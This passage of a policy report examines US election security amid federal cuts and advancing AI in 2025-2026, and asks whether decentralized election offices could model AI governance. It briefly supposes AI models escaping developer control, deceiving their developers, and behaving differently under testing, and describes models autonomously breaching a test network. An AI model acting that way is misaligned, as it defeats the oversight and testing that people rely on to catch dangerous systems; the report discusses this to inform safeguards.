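Senators then negotiated over a shorter moratorium, with exceptions for laws that protect children and laws on the use of a person's likeness. The second exception might have covered a law against faking a candidate's voice, but not one against faking a picture of a polling place. The compromise collapsed, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

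### The December 2025 order and after

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list the laws it objected to. It also called for a proposed federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Election deepfakes were not among the subjects named, though the order left room for officials to add others.

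An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Against an election deepfake law, it could make the free-speech arguments that had already succeeded in three states. But satirists, a platform and a political committee had brought those cases without the task force's help.

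The federal government has taken sides in at least one private case against Minnesota. The Justice Department supported Musk's company SpaceXAI in a case over the state's law on sexually explicit AI images, but Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4, 2026, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Election speech gets stronger constitutional protection than nude images of people who did not consent, so the ruling is weak evidence of how Minnesota's election law would fare.

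Federal preemption had not displaced the election deepfake laws by late 2026. Colorado's hearing officer was still deciding complaints in November, and Watters had blocked Montana's law on constitutional grounds, not because of a federal AI statute. Proposals for a national AI law continued that year, and their effect on election laws would depend on the wording. A bill that overrides rules on how companies develop AI models would probably not affect a ban on posting deceptive videos. One that overrides any state law "relating to" AI could void even a simple labeling rule, unless Congress made an exception for elections. Neither bill would affect a general law against lying about polling places, because such a law applies equally to a forged leaflet and a cloned voice.

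## Less federal help and stronger AI, 2025 to November 2026

While judges were striking down state deepfake laws, the federal government withdrew much of the free security help it had given election offices since 2018. States replaced part of it with their own staff, money and contacts. By late 2026, AI models could break into a hardened test network without human help. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 still went smoothly, though campaigns spent far more on AI-made advertising than they had in 2024.

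### What election offices lost

On February 2, 2025, two weeks after Trump returned to office, a place reserved for CISA sat empty at a meeting of state election directors in Washington, as an Associated Press photograph in Newsday showed. A month later, the agency wrote to Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees elections. CISA (2025) said it had completed a first review of its election security work, focused particularly on work about false information, and was taking action against employees who had taken part in that. It had then begun a wider review of all its election security funding, products, services and jobs, and had paused all work focused on election security until that review was complete. It had also stopped paying for several EI-ISAC activities, saying they no longer matched the department's priorities.

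CISA added that election offices could still use the services it offered to other kinds of critical infrastructure, including security assessments, help after a break-in and tabletop exercises. But the administration had also cut CISA's staff, and by July 2026 Oregon's secretary of state, Tobias Read, said that federal agencies like CISA had largely gone quiet.

The nonprofit Center for Internet Security lost about $10 million a year that had supported EI-ISAC and a sister center, MS-ISAC, which serves state and local governments. Al Schmidt, Pennsylvania's chief election official, wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem that he had seen CISA help prevent and handle security incidents. He worried about removing that support "without an adequate substitute," Spotlight PA (2025) reported.

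In a statement prepared for a congressional hearing, the Brennan Center (2026) reported that CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and more than 1,300 physical security assessments for local election jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024. The country has 8,000 to 10,000 local offices, so fewer than one in ten can have had a cybersecurity assessment in those two years, and about one in seven a physical one. Most offices therefore lost a service they had not used in that period. They also lost warnings about what was happening elsewhere, which could help an office without it having to request anything.

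EI-ISAC's online situation room had provided those warnings on Election Day. More than 1,000 people took part in 2024, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up* (2024). Members could report a threat and others could act on it within minutes. Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?* describes how Maine's cybersecurity director learned of harmful websites in time to block them.

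The room ran on a platform that the Department of Homeland Security supplied, so it closed when the agreement ended. Paul Lux, a Florida elections supervisor who chairs EI-ISAC, said on the day of the November 2025 elections that CISA had abandoned it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025). In place of the room, EI-ISAC sent members a written update every two hours. Two hours is a long wait in the kind of emergency that election offices had rehearsed. In 2024, Bucks County, Pennsylvania, saw a fake ballot video, investigated it and called it false in less than three hours.

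CISA ran its own war room in 2024 and briefed reporters every few hours. The day before the 2026 midterms, the New York Times reported that the agency would be largely absent this time, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The EAC lost its commissioners in July 2026. On July 10 the White House fired its two Democrats, Ben Hovland and Thomas Hicks, and a Republican, Christy McCormick, reportedly resigned (Johnson, 2026, *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*). Congress required the commission to be bipartisan, and Hovland said the firings could make people doubt that it still was. Many states rely on the EAC's approval when they buy voting machines, and small offices use its free guides.

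That same week the Justice Department warned all 50 states that it would prosecute election officials who knowingly kept noncitizens on the voter rolls. Several secretaries of state told Johnson that the federal government was now the biggest threat to elections in their state, ahead of foreign countries and AI. Johnson's interviewees included Read and Adrian Fontes of Arizona, both Democrats, and Republican officials might have answered differently. Still, an official who fears a federal investigation has reason to hesitate before letting a federal team examine the voter database, even if the offer of help is genuine.

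### What states built instead

In 2025, Iranian hackers defaced Arizona's public online portal for candidate biographies. The damage was mostly cosmetic, since machines that count votes should have no internet connection. Arizona had spent two years teaching county officials to expect this kind of attack, and now the state had to decide whom to call about a real one.

Fontes responded by having his office give counties security support directly and work more closely with state police, intelligence agencies and other states. He has good personal relationships with people at the Department of Homeland Security but no formal relationship with CISA. He told Johnson that Arizona and its partners had put together "a loose and often informal network of information sharing", which breaks no laws but is much less robust than what a responsible federal agency could offer.

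The federal government cannot close such a network by ending a contract, and people who met at Arizona's tabletop exercises already know one another. But the network depends on particular people staying in their jobs, and Fontes was up for reelection in 2026. It also helps only those who know someone in it. A new clerk in a rural county, or an official in a state whose secretary has fewer contacts, may not hear a warning that officials in Phoenix received hours earlier.

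To try to keep EI-ISAC running, the Center for Internet Security began charging for membership in June 2025, after many states had already set their budgets. About half the states and 3,000 local organizations of all kinds had signed up for some form of paid membership when Governing reported on the change, and Lux put the number of election offices at 500. EI-ISAC had more than 3,700 members at the end of 2023, when membership was free.

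The drop is less severe than it looks from those two figures. John Gilligan, the center's chief executive, said the center had not cut off any services to members who had yet to pay, and that the federal government was still sharing its threat information. Some states may also buy a membership that covers all their counties. But the center may eventually reduce what it gives to offices that never pay. Lux said finding an extra $1,000 was "nearly impossible" for some small jurisdictions, and advised them to sign up anyway and argue about the money later.

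Other states bought cheaper kinds of protection. In 2026, several Oregon counties offered a service that texts or emails voters as their ballots move through the mail and when officials accept them. Read put the cost at pennies per voter per election. The messages make it harder to convince voters that someone threw their ballots away, though they don't stop hackers.

In the spring of 2025, 87% of local election officials thought it important that state and local governments make up for the federal cuts (Brennan Center, *Local Election Officials Survey 2025*, 2025). By early 2026, 75% said that their state or local government had provided nothing extra to make up for them (Brennan Center, *Local Election Officials Survey 2026*, 2026).

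### What local offices can do with AI

The two surveys also show how quickly local offices have taken up AI. The 2025 survey had 858 responses and the 2026 survey 834.

| Local election officials who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in their work | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| Want government guidance on using AI | 31% | 40% | 46% |
| Have heard from companies selling AI products | Not given | 15% | 19% |
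| Need a bigger budget over the next five years | Not given | 75% | 80% |
| Are satisfied with federal support | 52% | About half | 45% |

The rise from 8% to 16% is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error is three points. The 16% level is less certain, because about one in ten of the invited officials responded in each year. The Brennan Center weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, but it could not correct for the possibility that overworked clerks with no interest in new software are also less likely to answer online surveys. The weighting reflects the number of offices, thousands of which are tiny, so the figure does not measure the share of voters who live where an office uses AI.

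Officials who use AI mainly ask it to draft social media posts and make graphics. In 2026, 63% of officials were concerned that AI would make their own jobs harder or more dangerous, about four times the share who used it.

In March 2026, four months before its commissioners left, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission published five case studies with research help from NCSL. One office had AI draft a year of social media posts, which staff then corrected for tone and local detail. Another used it to turn manuals into short training modules for particular poll worker jobs, each with quiz questions.

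The forecasting example was the most careful. Staff gave a model data from five earlier primaries and had it predict turnout on days for which they already knew the turnout. They adjusted the method until the predictions matched the real figures. Partway through a new primary, they used it to predict turnout on the remaining days from the first day's turnout. A one-person office could do the same in an afternoon with a spreadsheet, and would know how much to trust the result.

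Other examples went less smoothly. A transcription tool inserted inappropriate words that nobody at the meeting had spoken, and confused people with similar voices. The first attempt to assign poll workers to shifts did not meet all the constraints, such as party balance, training and conflicts between workers. The commission's safeguards also say never to put personal information into an AI tool, yet scheduling poll workers involves their names, skills and conflicts with one another. An office could replace the names with codes, but the commission's scheduling example doesn't mention this.

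All five cases concern an office's own paperwork. None uses AI to answer voters directly or to protect a network.

Arizona State University's AI & Elections Clinic, which grew out of Fontes's advisory committee, offers training and works with the Elections Group, one of the organizations behind the 2023 exercise. The clinic reported in its newsletter, *Learning Curve*, that after an hour-long introduction to AI, officials' average confidence in their own understanding rose from 4.81 to 6.98 on a scale of 1 to 10. Their sense of having the tools to start using AI rose from 4.04 to 6.40.

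The officials were rating themselves after a friendly talk, and confidence can rise faster than skill. A better test would ask them to find the mistake in an AI-written voter notice. Their comments were more informative than the averages. One official would not adopt something that might threaten future pay or employment, and another said their office did not promote AI because of its water use and environmental effects.

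Researchers at Georgetown University, who worked with the clinic, saw officials' limited technical skills and their offices' lack of money as the main barriers. Written policies on AI were also rare. In the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Bringing AI to the Ballot Box*, Lia Merivaki said that the election community had spent heavily on defending itself against AI but had not made a proportionate effort to teach officials how to use it.

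Merivaki also gave an example of a seemingly sensible use of AI that can go wrong, in which an office finds voters whose records lack some information and writes to them to confirm that they are citizens. Merivaki said this violates federal law, and it could frighten eligible voters or give activists a list of people to challenge. Missing information usually means little, because data entry errors are common in voter records. After the Justice Department's July letter, officials had a stronger incentive to run such searches, but also more to fear from running them badly.

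### Georgia's ballot-secrecy flaw

By then, AI had also become useful to people looking for weaknesses in voting systems. In 2022, researchers disclosed a flaw in vote-counting software from Dominion Voting Systems, now called Liberty Vote. Election offices publish data about individual ballots so that outsiders can check the count. The ballots are supposed to appear in scrambled order, but the flaw made it possible to work out the order in which people had cast them. Dominion released a fix the next year. About 21 states were using the software at the time.

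In 2026 Max Springer, a researcher at Princeton University, used public voter records and roughly $20 worth of AI credits to reconstruct the order of nearly all the in-person ballots in the Georgia counties he studied. The order alone does not reveal how anyone voted, but with one more public record he matched 2,200 votes in two counties to individual voters, as *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026) reported. Springer wrote that the method could work in other counties.

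AI made the four-year-old flaw easier to exploit, though Springer did not need AI to find it. Previously, someone who wanted to know how an employee or a neighbor had voted would have needed the skill to write the software or the money to hire someone who could. Security researchers told the Associated Press that rapid advances in AI made a repair more urgent (*The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, 2026).

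Georgia had not fixed the problem. The secretary of state's office told Gibson that there had been no significant software updates since 2019. It had sent counties guidance and planned to withhold some election data in November. Withholding data was probably the best available option a few weeks before an election, when replacing software in every county would have been riskier. But it also meant that outsiders lost some of the information they could have used to check the count. Georgia had more reason than most states to want outside checks because it had been at the center of false claims about the 2020 election.

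No one knows how many other states are exposed, because no central database records which jurisdictions have installed the repair.

Philip Stark, a retired statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who invented a widely used method of auditing paper ballots, warned against reading too much into such discoveries. He compared a flaw to a key left under a doormat, since finding the key does not mean anyone has opened the door. He called the systems "garbage" from a cybersecurity point of view but said there was no direct evidence that anyone had used their flaws to change the outcome of a federal election.

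### How far AI attackers have come

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately added a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, about a sixth of the membership fee that Lux said some small jurisdictions could not afford.

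Progress had been fast. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this network, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. An attacker using the public version of a model would have to get around its safeguards first. The lack of defenders is fairly realistic, though, because many local election offices have no full-time employee and nobody watching the network at night or on weekends.

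A successful attack on an election office would most likely reach its email, website, voter registration system or unofficial results page. Altered registration records might send voters to the wrong polling place, and a false total on an official .gov page would be far more convincing than a deepfake. Neither would change the votes on paper ballots, so officials could recover the true count.

That protection is weaker in some places. Louisiana still uses paperless machines statewide on Election Day, which leave nothing to recount. About 23% of registered voters live where everyone who votes in person uses a touchscreen that prints the ballot. Studies show that voters often miss mistakes on the printout, so a hacked touchscreen might print the wrong choice without the voter noticing.

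### Free cyber-defense models

AI companies can also give defenders stronger models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered voting-system makers registered with the EAC special access to its most capable models for cyber defense, along with Codex Security, a tool that finds software flaws and helps repair them. On October 20 it announced that it had also offered the model access to state election authorities for free and was working with other election vendors. OpenAI did not report how many had accepted.

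Anthropic's broader program, Project Glasswing, was not designed for elections. It began in April 2026, when the company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability and let selected organizations use it to secure their own software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

The offer makes most sense for voting machine makers, which have the code, engineers who can judge whether a reported flaw is real, and customers in many states who benefit from a single repair. It came to the states two weeks before Election Day, when no careful official would change anything important. It could help them more before 2028.

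Neither offer reaches county clerks directly. Local offices were not on OpenAI's list, and few could use such a model even if they were. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said at a Georgetown conference days before the midterms that poor communication between AI companies and election officials left officials without access to useful technology. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that officials who do have access often lack the skills and time to use it.

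Georgia's case also suggests that finding flaws sooner has limited value if offices are slow to repair them. A stronger model could have found that flaw years earlier, but it had been public since 2022 and the repair available since 2023. The slow part was testing and installing new software across a whole state, which takes staff, money and a gap between elections. If AI finds ten times as many flaws, offices that cannot install one repair in three years will have a longer list of known weaknesses, and anyone else running the same model will have that list too.

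### The midterms of November 3, 2026

AI was most visible in the campaign's advertising. By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had identified 220 ads made with AI, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. The project said its count was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. The figures appear in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by Xinhua, China's state news agency. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton, and another Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Many of the ads carried no label.

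The dollar figure probably reflects what campaigns paid to run the ads, so it is a poor measure of whether they persuaded anyone. The ads were the fastest-growing use of AI, but they did not create much work for election offices. Officials in the Bipartisan Policy Center's 2024 exercises had agreed that correcting fakes about candidates was not their job.

Fakes about the voting process were rarer. During the November 2025 elections, someone posted an AI-made image of fake Utah results before the polls closed. Lieutenant Governor Deirdre Henderson, the state's chief election official, warned voters about it on X, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Election offices had rehearsed for similar fakes, and Henderson responded as they had planned. The image was also easy to refute because no real results existed yet.

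Foreign operatives also used AI. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that had tried to place almost 100 invented news stories, under the names of seven fake reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed wrote that the operatives had used ChatGPT to create the reporters and write their articles, and that legitimate outlets had published some of them. OpenAI could catch the operation because the operatives were its customers, but an election office could hardly have done so.

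Some officials changed their advice to voters. In 2024, several states told voters to look for odd blinking as a sign of fabricated video. In mid-October 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, warned that fabricated images, audio and video had become harder to recognize. She also warned people not to rely on chatbots for polling places, deadlines or voting requirements, as the local news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026).

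Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, fewer than the warnings might suggest. Many more got election information from AI without looking for it. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, two in five voters said they had already received election details from an AI summary in their search results. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots and search summaries answered questions about voting rules accurately 92% to 95% of the time, though they were less accurate in Spanish.

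Election Day brought small glitches and few major problems, according to *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026). A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at a polling place in Ohio. *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that equipment trouble in New York and Florida led people to claim, without evidence, that Democrats were interfering with the vote. Participants in the 2024 exercises had predicted that rumors would grow from real malfunctions, and these rumors did not depend on AI.

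One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services, as well as five surges of traffic to the page where voters look up ballot drop boxes. By 9:30 that evening, security analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*). Nobody appears to have shown that AI was behind the attempts or disrupted voting anywhere.

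Experts had most feared disruption by the federal government. The administration had threatened to prosecute election officials, send agents to polling places and seize voting machines. It mostly did not do these things on Election Day, according to *Voting Experts Feared "Chaos" on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026), but election lawyers still expected aggressive challenges to results that the president disliked.

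Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026) attributes the calm to officials' preparation. Preparation surely helped with the ordinary problems, such as broken scanners and the Ohio bomb threat. It is harder to credit preparation with the lack of AI attacks because, as in 2024, few people may have attempted any.

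The national picture was also less complete in 2026 than in 2024. Analysts can count only what offices report to them, and CISA was no longer gathering reports from every state in a war room. Three weeks before the vote, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weaker cooperation between federal agencies, states and companies. In 2024, federal intelligence agencies needed a day to attribute the fake Georgia video to Russian actors, so one quiet evening in 2026 does not rule out an operation identified later.

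## Can election offices be a model for governing advanced AI?

Election offices got through the 2024 and 2026 elections without serious damage from AI, and no national authority was in charge of them. It is harder to say whether such a scattered system could also manage advanced AI. The most capable general-purpose models can now carry out long tasks and break into networks unaided, and a handful of companies make most of them.

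### Why many small authorities might work

In a 1932 US Supreme Court dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis argued that one state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". What happened to state election deepfake laws partly supports his argument. Judges struck down California's ban and Hawaii's law, but the Texas and Minnesota bans stayed in force, and legislators elsewhere can now see which wording failed. If Congress had adopted California's wording for the whole country, one ruling might have left every state without a rule.

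To serve as laboratories for policy, states also have to record their results. New Mexico published no evidence that its deepfake campaign had taught people to handle fakes better, and Arizona published none for its tabletop exercise. States that borrowed these ideas learned what an election office could do without learning whether it worked.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom explained more precisely when small authorities do well. She studied polycentric systems, in which many independent bodies make decisions about overlapping matters. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared policing in 80 American metropolitan areas. The most efficient areas had many separate departments patrolling the streets but only a few bodies running crime laboratories and radio dispatch. Patrolling depends on knowing a neighborhood, while a laboratory needs expensive equipment and enough cases to keep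 it busy.

Warning voters about a false polling place resembles patrolling, but testing whether an AI model can break into a power company's computers is laboratory work that no county could do well. Ostrom's findings therefore support using election offices as a model for only part of AI governance.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for local preparation because of the way AI spreads. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues expect that controlling which models exist, and who can use them, will become harder as more developers learn to build capable ones, so societies will also have to limit the harm from models already in use. The paper divides such measures into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage, and election manipulation is one of its examples. Elections already have all three kinds of protection. A law against lying about polling hours discourages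 the lie, a rule that staff must call back to confirm an order keeps a fake order from working, and paper ballots let officials recover the true count.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024, expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue for resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover. They think keeping powerful models in a few hands creates single points of failure, because a society that relied on that restriction would be unprepared if it failed. Thousands of well-prepared local election offices would be close to what they recommend.

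Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on how much time there is to adapt. In 2026, AI models took about eight months to go from beating the UK AI Security Institute's weakly defended test network to beating its hardened one. They could reply that attackers still have to use such abilities against real defenders, and that nobody has shown that AI disrupted the midterms. But as of 2026, Georgia had not installed a 2023 fix for its vote-counting software, and offices that move at that speed are adapting far more slowly than the models are improving.

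### Objections and replies

Brandeis assumed that a failed experiment would hurt only the state that tried it. That is a fair assumption about ice licenses, but an AI model that one state fails to check can be used to attack a hospital in another. Supporters of decentralization can answer that a polycentric system includes large bodies as well as small ones. New Hampshire, for example, traced its fake Biden call with the help of phone companies. This is a sound reply, but anyone who makes it has to accept that the state could not have traced the call alone.

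Election offices also cannot inspect a model, see what its users ask for or read a company's internal test results. Few have anyone who would know what to look for. *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* (Fernández Gibaja, 2025) draws on more than a year of talks between International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, and electoral authorities and civil society groups in over 70 countries. Australia's former electoral commissioner, Tom Rogers, complained that "we're being forced to become experts on AI". Many of the authorities in these talks run national elections but still lack the computing power for complex AI systems.

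Officials can often manage the effects of a technology without understanding how it works. Bucks County exposed a staged video because its staff knew what their own envelopes looked like, and the manager of a water plant has similar knowledge of its pumps. Such knowledge helps when staff can see the harm where they work, but not when a model has learned to deceive its developer, because people outside the company may see no sign of it.

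Partisanship is another concern. In about four-fifths of states, one person holds the powers of the chief election official. *Unilateral Election Administration* (Martin, 2026) surveyed the election codes of 11 states and found wide discretion over matters from voter registration to voting equipment. As of 2025, four states had chief election officials who denied that Trump lost in 2020. Martin, a law professor, thinks elections and lawsuits are weak checks on such officials, and prefers rules that apply before any damage is done. A state could require a judge's approval before an official cancels voter registrations in bulk, or require candidates for the post to have experience administering elections.

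A state AI regulator would need similar protection, since AI companies can spend more on influencing it than most people who lobby a secretary of state. But political control of a national body can do wider damage. The EAC's loss of all its commissioners in July 2026 affected the whole country, while a partisan secretary of state has no power over elections in other states.

Critics can also point out that state deepfake laws apply to the people who make and post fakes and mostly don't apply to the companies whose software they used. Legislatures chose that approach, and some states have since passed laws that apply directly to AI developers.

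### Five jobs compared

The table compares what election offices did in 2024 with what would be needed in a serious incident, such as criminals using an AI model to hack hospitals or a model escaping its developer's control.

| Job | Election offices in 2024 | A serious incident involving advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the problem | Staff recognized false claims about their own ballots, deadlines and records | Someone has to connect the damage to a model, which usually takes the developer's records |
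| Warning the public | Officials corrected false claims, in one case in less than three hours | Local officials tell people which services are down and what to do |
| Compelling a developer | No power; five officials wrote to Elon Musk | Someone can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Testing before release | None; officials tried models that were already in public use | Specialists test for hacking, weapons and deception, with full access to the model |
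| Coordinating across states | A voluntary center shared warnings, with more than 1,000 people in its online room on Election Day | Warnings reach every affected industry within minutes, at any hour |

Warning the public is the job that carries over best. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, people need to know which emergency rooms are open, and a local official can tell them faster and more credibly than a federal agency. The 2024 lesson about partners also applies, because a company that has just lost control of its model would need someone else to vouch for its account, as the local Republican Party did for Bucks County.

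Election offices' ways of spotting AI problems carry over only partly to more advanced systems. A county clerk can show that a deadline is wrong without knowing which chatbot gave it. A hospital's technicians can tell that someone has broken into its network, but they may not be able to tell whether the intruder used AI, or which company's AI it was. An AI developer can check its own users' activity, as OpenAI did when it caught Iranian operatives planting fake news stories.

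Coordination worked in 2024 largely because the federal government paid for it. The informal network Arizona has since built shows that states can replace some of what they lost. However, an attack on hospitals or banks would involve industries that secretaries of state do not normally deal with.

### Ten days for Grok, hours for an attack

In 2024 election officials had to persuade a company to fix its product, and it took weeks. The right-hand column shows an invented attack in which an AI agent breaks into a software supplier that serves 60 county governments, starting at 6 p.m. on a Friday.

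| Step | Grok's false ballot deadlines, 2024 | Invented attack |
|---|---|---|
| The harm spreads | Within hours | By 9 p.m., the agent has passwords for all 60 counties |
| Officials find out | While the posts were spreading | 8 a.m. on Saturday, 14 hours after the start |
| The company stops the source | After 10 days | Needed within 3 hours |
| Officials write a public letter | After 15 days | Too late to affect the attack |
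| The company adds a lasting safeguard | After 36 days | Needed before the agent's next target, perhaps that weekend |

An attack at this speed is plausible. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which involved no AI, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world within hours.

Formal legal powers would also struggle to keep up. California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would give an outside verifier up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company could meet any of these deadlines and still report after all 60 counties had lost their files, when the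 report could only help prevent later attacks.

In the first 14 hours, the best protection would be the developer's own monitoring and whatever the counties had prepared. A county with off-network backups could restore its files, and one with a paper phone list could reach its supplier at night. Election offices have practiced this kind of work in tabletop exercises, which other public bodies could copy cheaply.

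### How voting systems win approval

Certifying voting systems is a closer precedent for testing AI models than deepfake laws or voter guidance are. Congress gave this job to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in 2002. Before that, NASED, the association of state election directors, qualified voting systems against federal standards, according to the EAC's *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025).

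The EAC writes the standards, and states can choose whether to adopt them. The current version, from 2021, has 15 broad principles, such as equal access for voters, and under them more than 1,000 specific requirements, such as how a scanner treats a faint mark and what temperatures it must withstand. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, helps develop the standards and evaluates the laboratories that want to do the testing. The EAC's commissioners vote on which ones to accredit.

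The manufacturer of a voting system hires an accredited laboratory to test it. Before the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) issues a certificate, the laboratory hands over the source code and digital signatures of the files, which can later be used to check that a machine is running the software the laboratory tested. According to a presentation by the EAC (2025), testing under the current standards covers 1,200 requirements and takes 6,000 hours of work over a year. There were only two accredited laboratories, in Alabama and Colorado.

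The U.S. Election Assistance Commission certified the first voting system under its 2021 standards in July 2025, more than four years after adopting them. The commission's *Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026) shows that an update took 323 days from application to certification, including 105 days before the commission accepted the application.

States decide how much of the federal certification program to require. The EAC counts 41 states that require some part of it. Some of these require full federal certification, while others accept testing to federal standards or by an accredited laboratory. Some states run their own programs instead. *Creating a regulatory ecosystem* (Bieber, 2025) describes California's program, in which a state office tests voting systems and the public can comment on the results. In August 2019, California's secretary of state withdrew approval from every system that had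 not passed tests under the state's newer standards.

Local offices test the machines again before each election. Staff run a stack of marked ballots through a scanner, and if the stack has 60 votes for one candidate and 40 for another, the scanner must report 60 and 40. After the election, many states check a sample of the paper ballots against the machine count. One method compares randomly chosen ballots with the machine's record of each. If the winner's margin is two percentage points, checking about 310 ballots and finding that they all match limits the chance of confirming a wrong winner to at most 5%. The number of ballots needed is almost the same for a contest with 50,000 votes as for one with 5 million.

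The 2021 standards require systems to be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot change the result without leaving evidence. Paper ballots provide that evidence. Officials can use them to discover and correct a wrong count, so certification does not have to find every flaw.

### What carries over to AI models

Few writers seem to have compared voting-system certification with AI regulation. Bieber, a German political scientist, does, and he calls California's system a possible blueprint. He contrasts it with the usual response to AI, in which a government appoints an expert commission and the technology has changed by the time the commission reports. California instead built permanent offices with steady funding and one official clearly in charge, and they repeat the same tests as products change. Bieber acknowledges that voting technology changes less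 than AI and usually contains no algorithmic systems. Writers on AI audits also look to other industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of leading AI companies, cites the Food and Drug Administration's rule on accredited certifiers.

The division of labor would transfer well. One body writes the standards, independent laboratories do the testing, and a public agency checks the laboratories. Digital signatures would also help a regulator confirm that the model a company sells is the one testers examined. The signature would have to cover the instructions and tools the company adds to the model, since these can change its behavior without changing the model itself.

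An AI regulator would also inherit the system's weak points. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to please them. The FRONTIER Act would likewise have the largest AI developers hire their own verifiers, though it would have Congress's audit agency report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

A bigger difference is that a voting machine's count is either right or wrong. A scanner that reports 61 votes from 60 ballots has failed. Nobody can write a complete list of what a general-purpose model should and should not do, so testers look for particular dangers, and a model may pass because nobody thought of the right test. A year of testing would also take longer than many AI models stay on the market before a newer one replaces them.

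Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Brazil reduces a similar risk with voting machines by running an "integrity test," in which an independent facility checks some of the machines in a public place on election day. The equivalent for AI would be to keep checking samples of a model's work after release.

Albania's experience shows why tests in real use matter. In its 2025 partial mayoral elections, officials tried an AI tool that read ballots as staff held them up, but used it in only 3% of polling places. International IDEA's *From pilot to policy* reports that the tool worked well at first. Later that night, tired workers began holding up ballots too briefly, and the tool sometimes counted a vote twice. It also missed valid ballots whose marks had faded with handling. Officials also counted by hand, so neither fault could change the result. The effects of an AI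 model often can't be corrected this way. A hospital can restore its files after an attack, but nobody can take back stolen patient records or instructions for making a weapon.

States also decide which voting machines their counties can use, so manufacturers need a state's approval to sell to its counties. A state can refuse to buy an AI model for its own offices, but a hacker in another country can still use it.

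The certification system also depends on its posts being filled. In *Tally Vote Package Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1*, Hicks (2026) asked fellow commissioners in March to approve a new manual for the testing laboratories. By mid-July all the commissioners, including Hicks, were gone. *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026) reported that staff could still certify systems, and that in September the agency approved the first open-source voting machine after nearly two years of work. But the agency cannot update its standards without commissioners. Barbara Simons, a member of its board of advisors, described the standards as "frozen in time".

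The freeze probably extends to the laboratories. Under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Certification and Testing of Voting Systems*, only a vote of the commission can accredit a laboratory or remove its accreditation. In December 2025 Congress also made penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system, a condition of certification, and put the commissioners in charge of choosing the testers. An AI testing agency with the same structure could lose the ability to update its tests just when models were changing fastest.

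### State laws on AI developers

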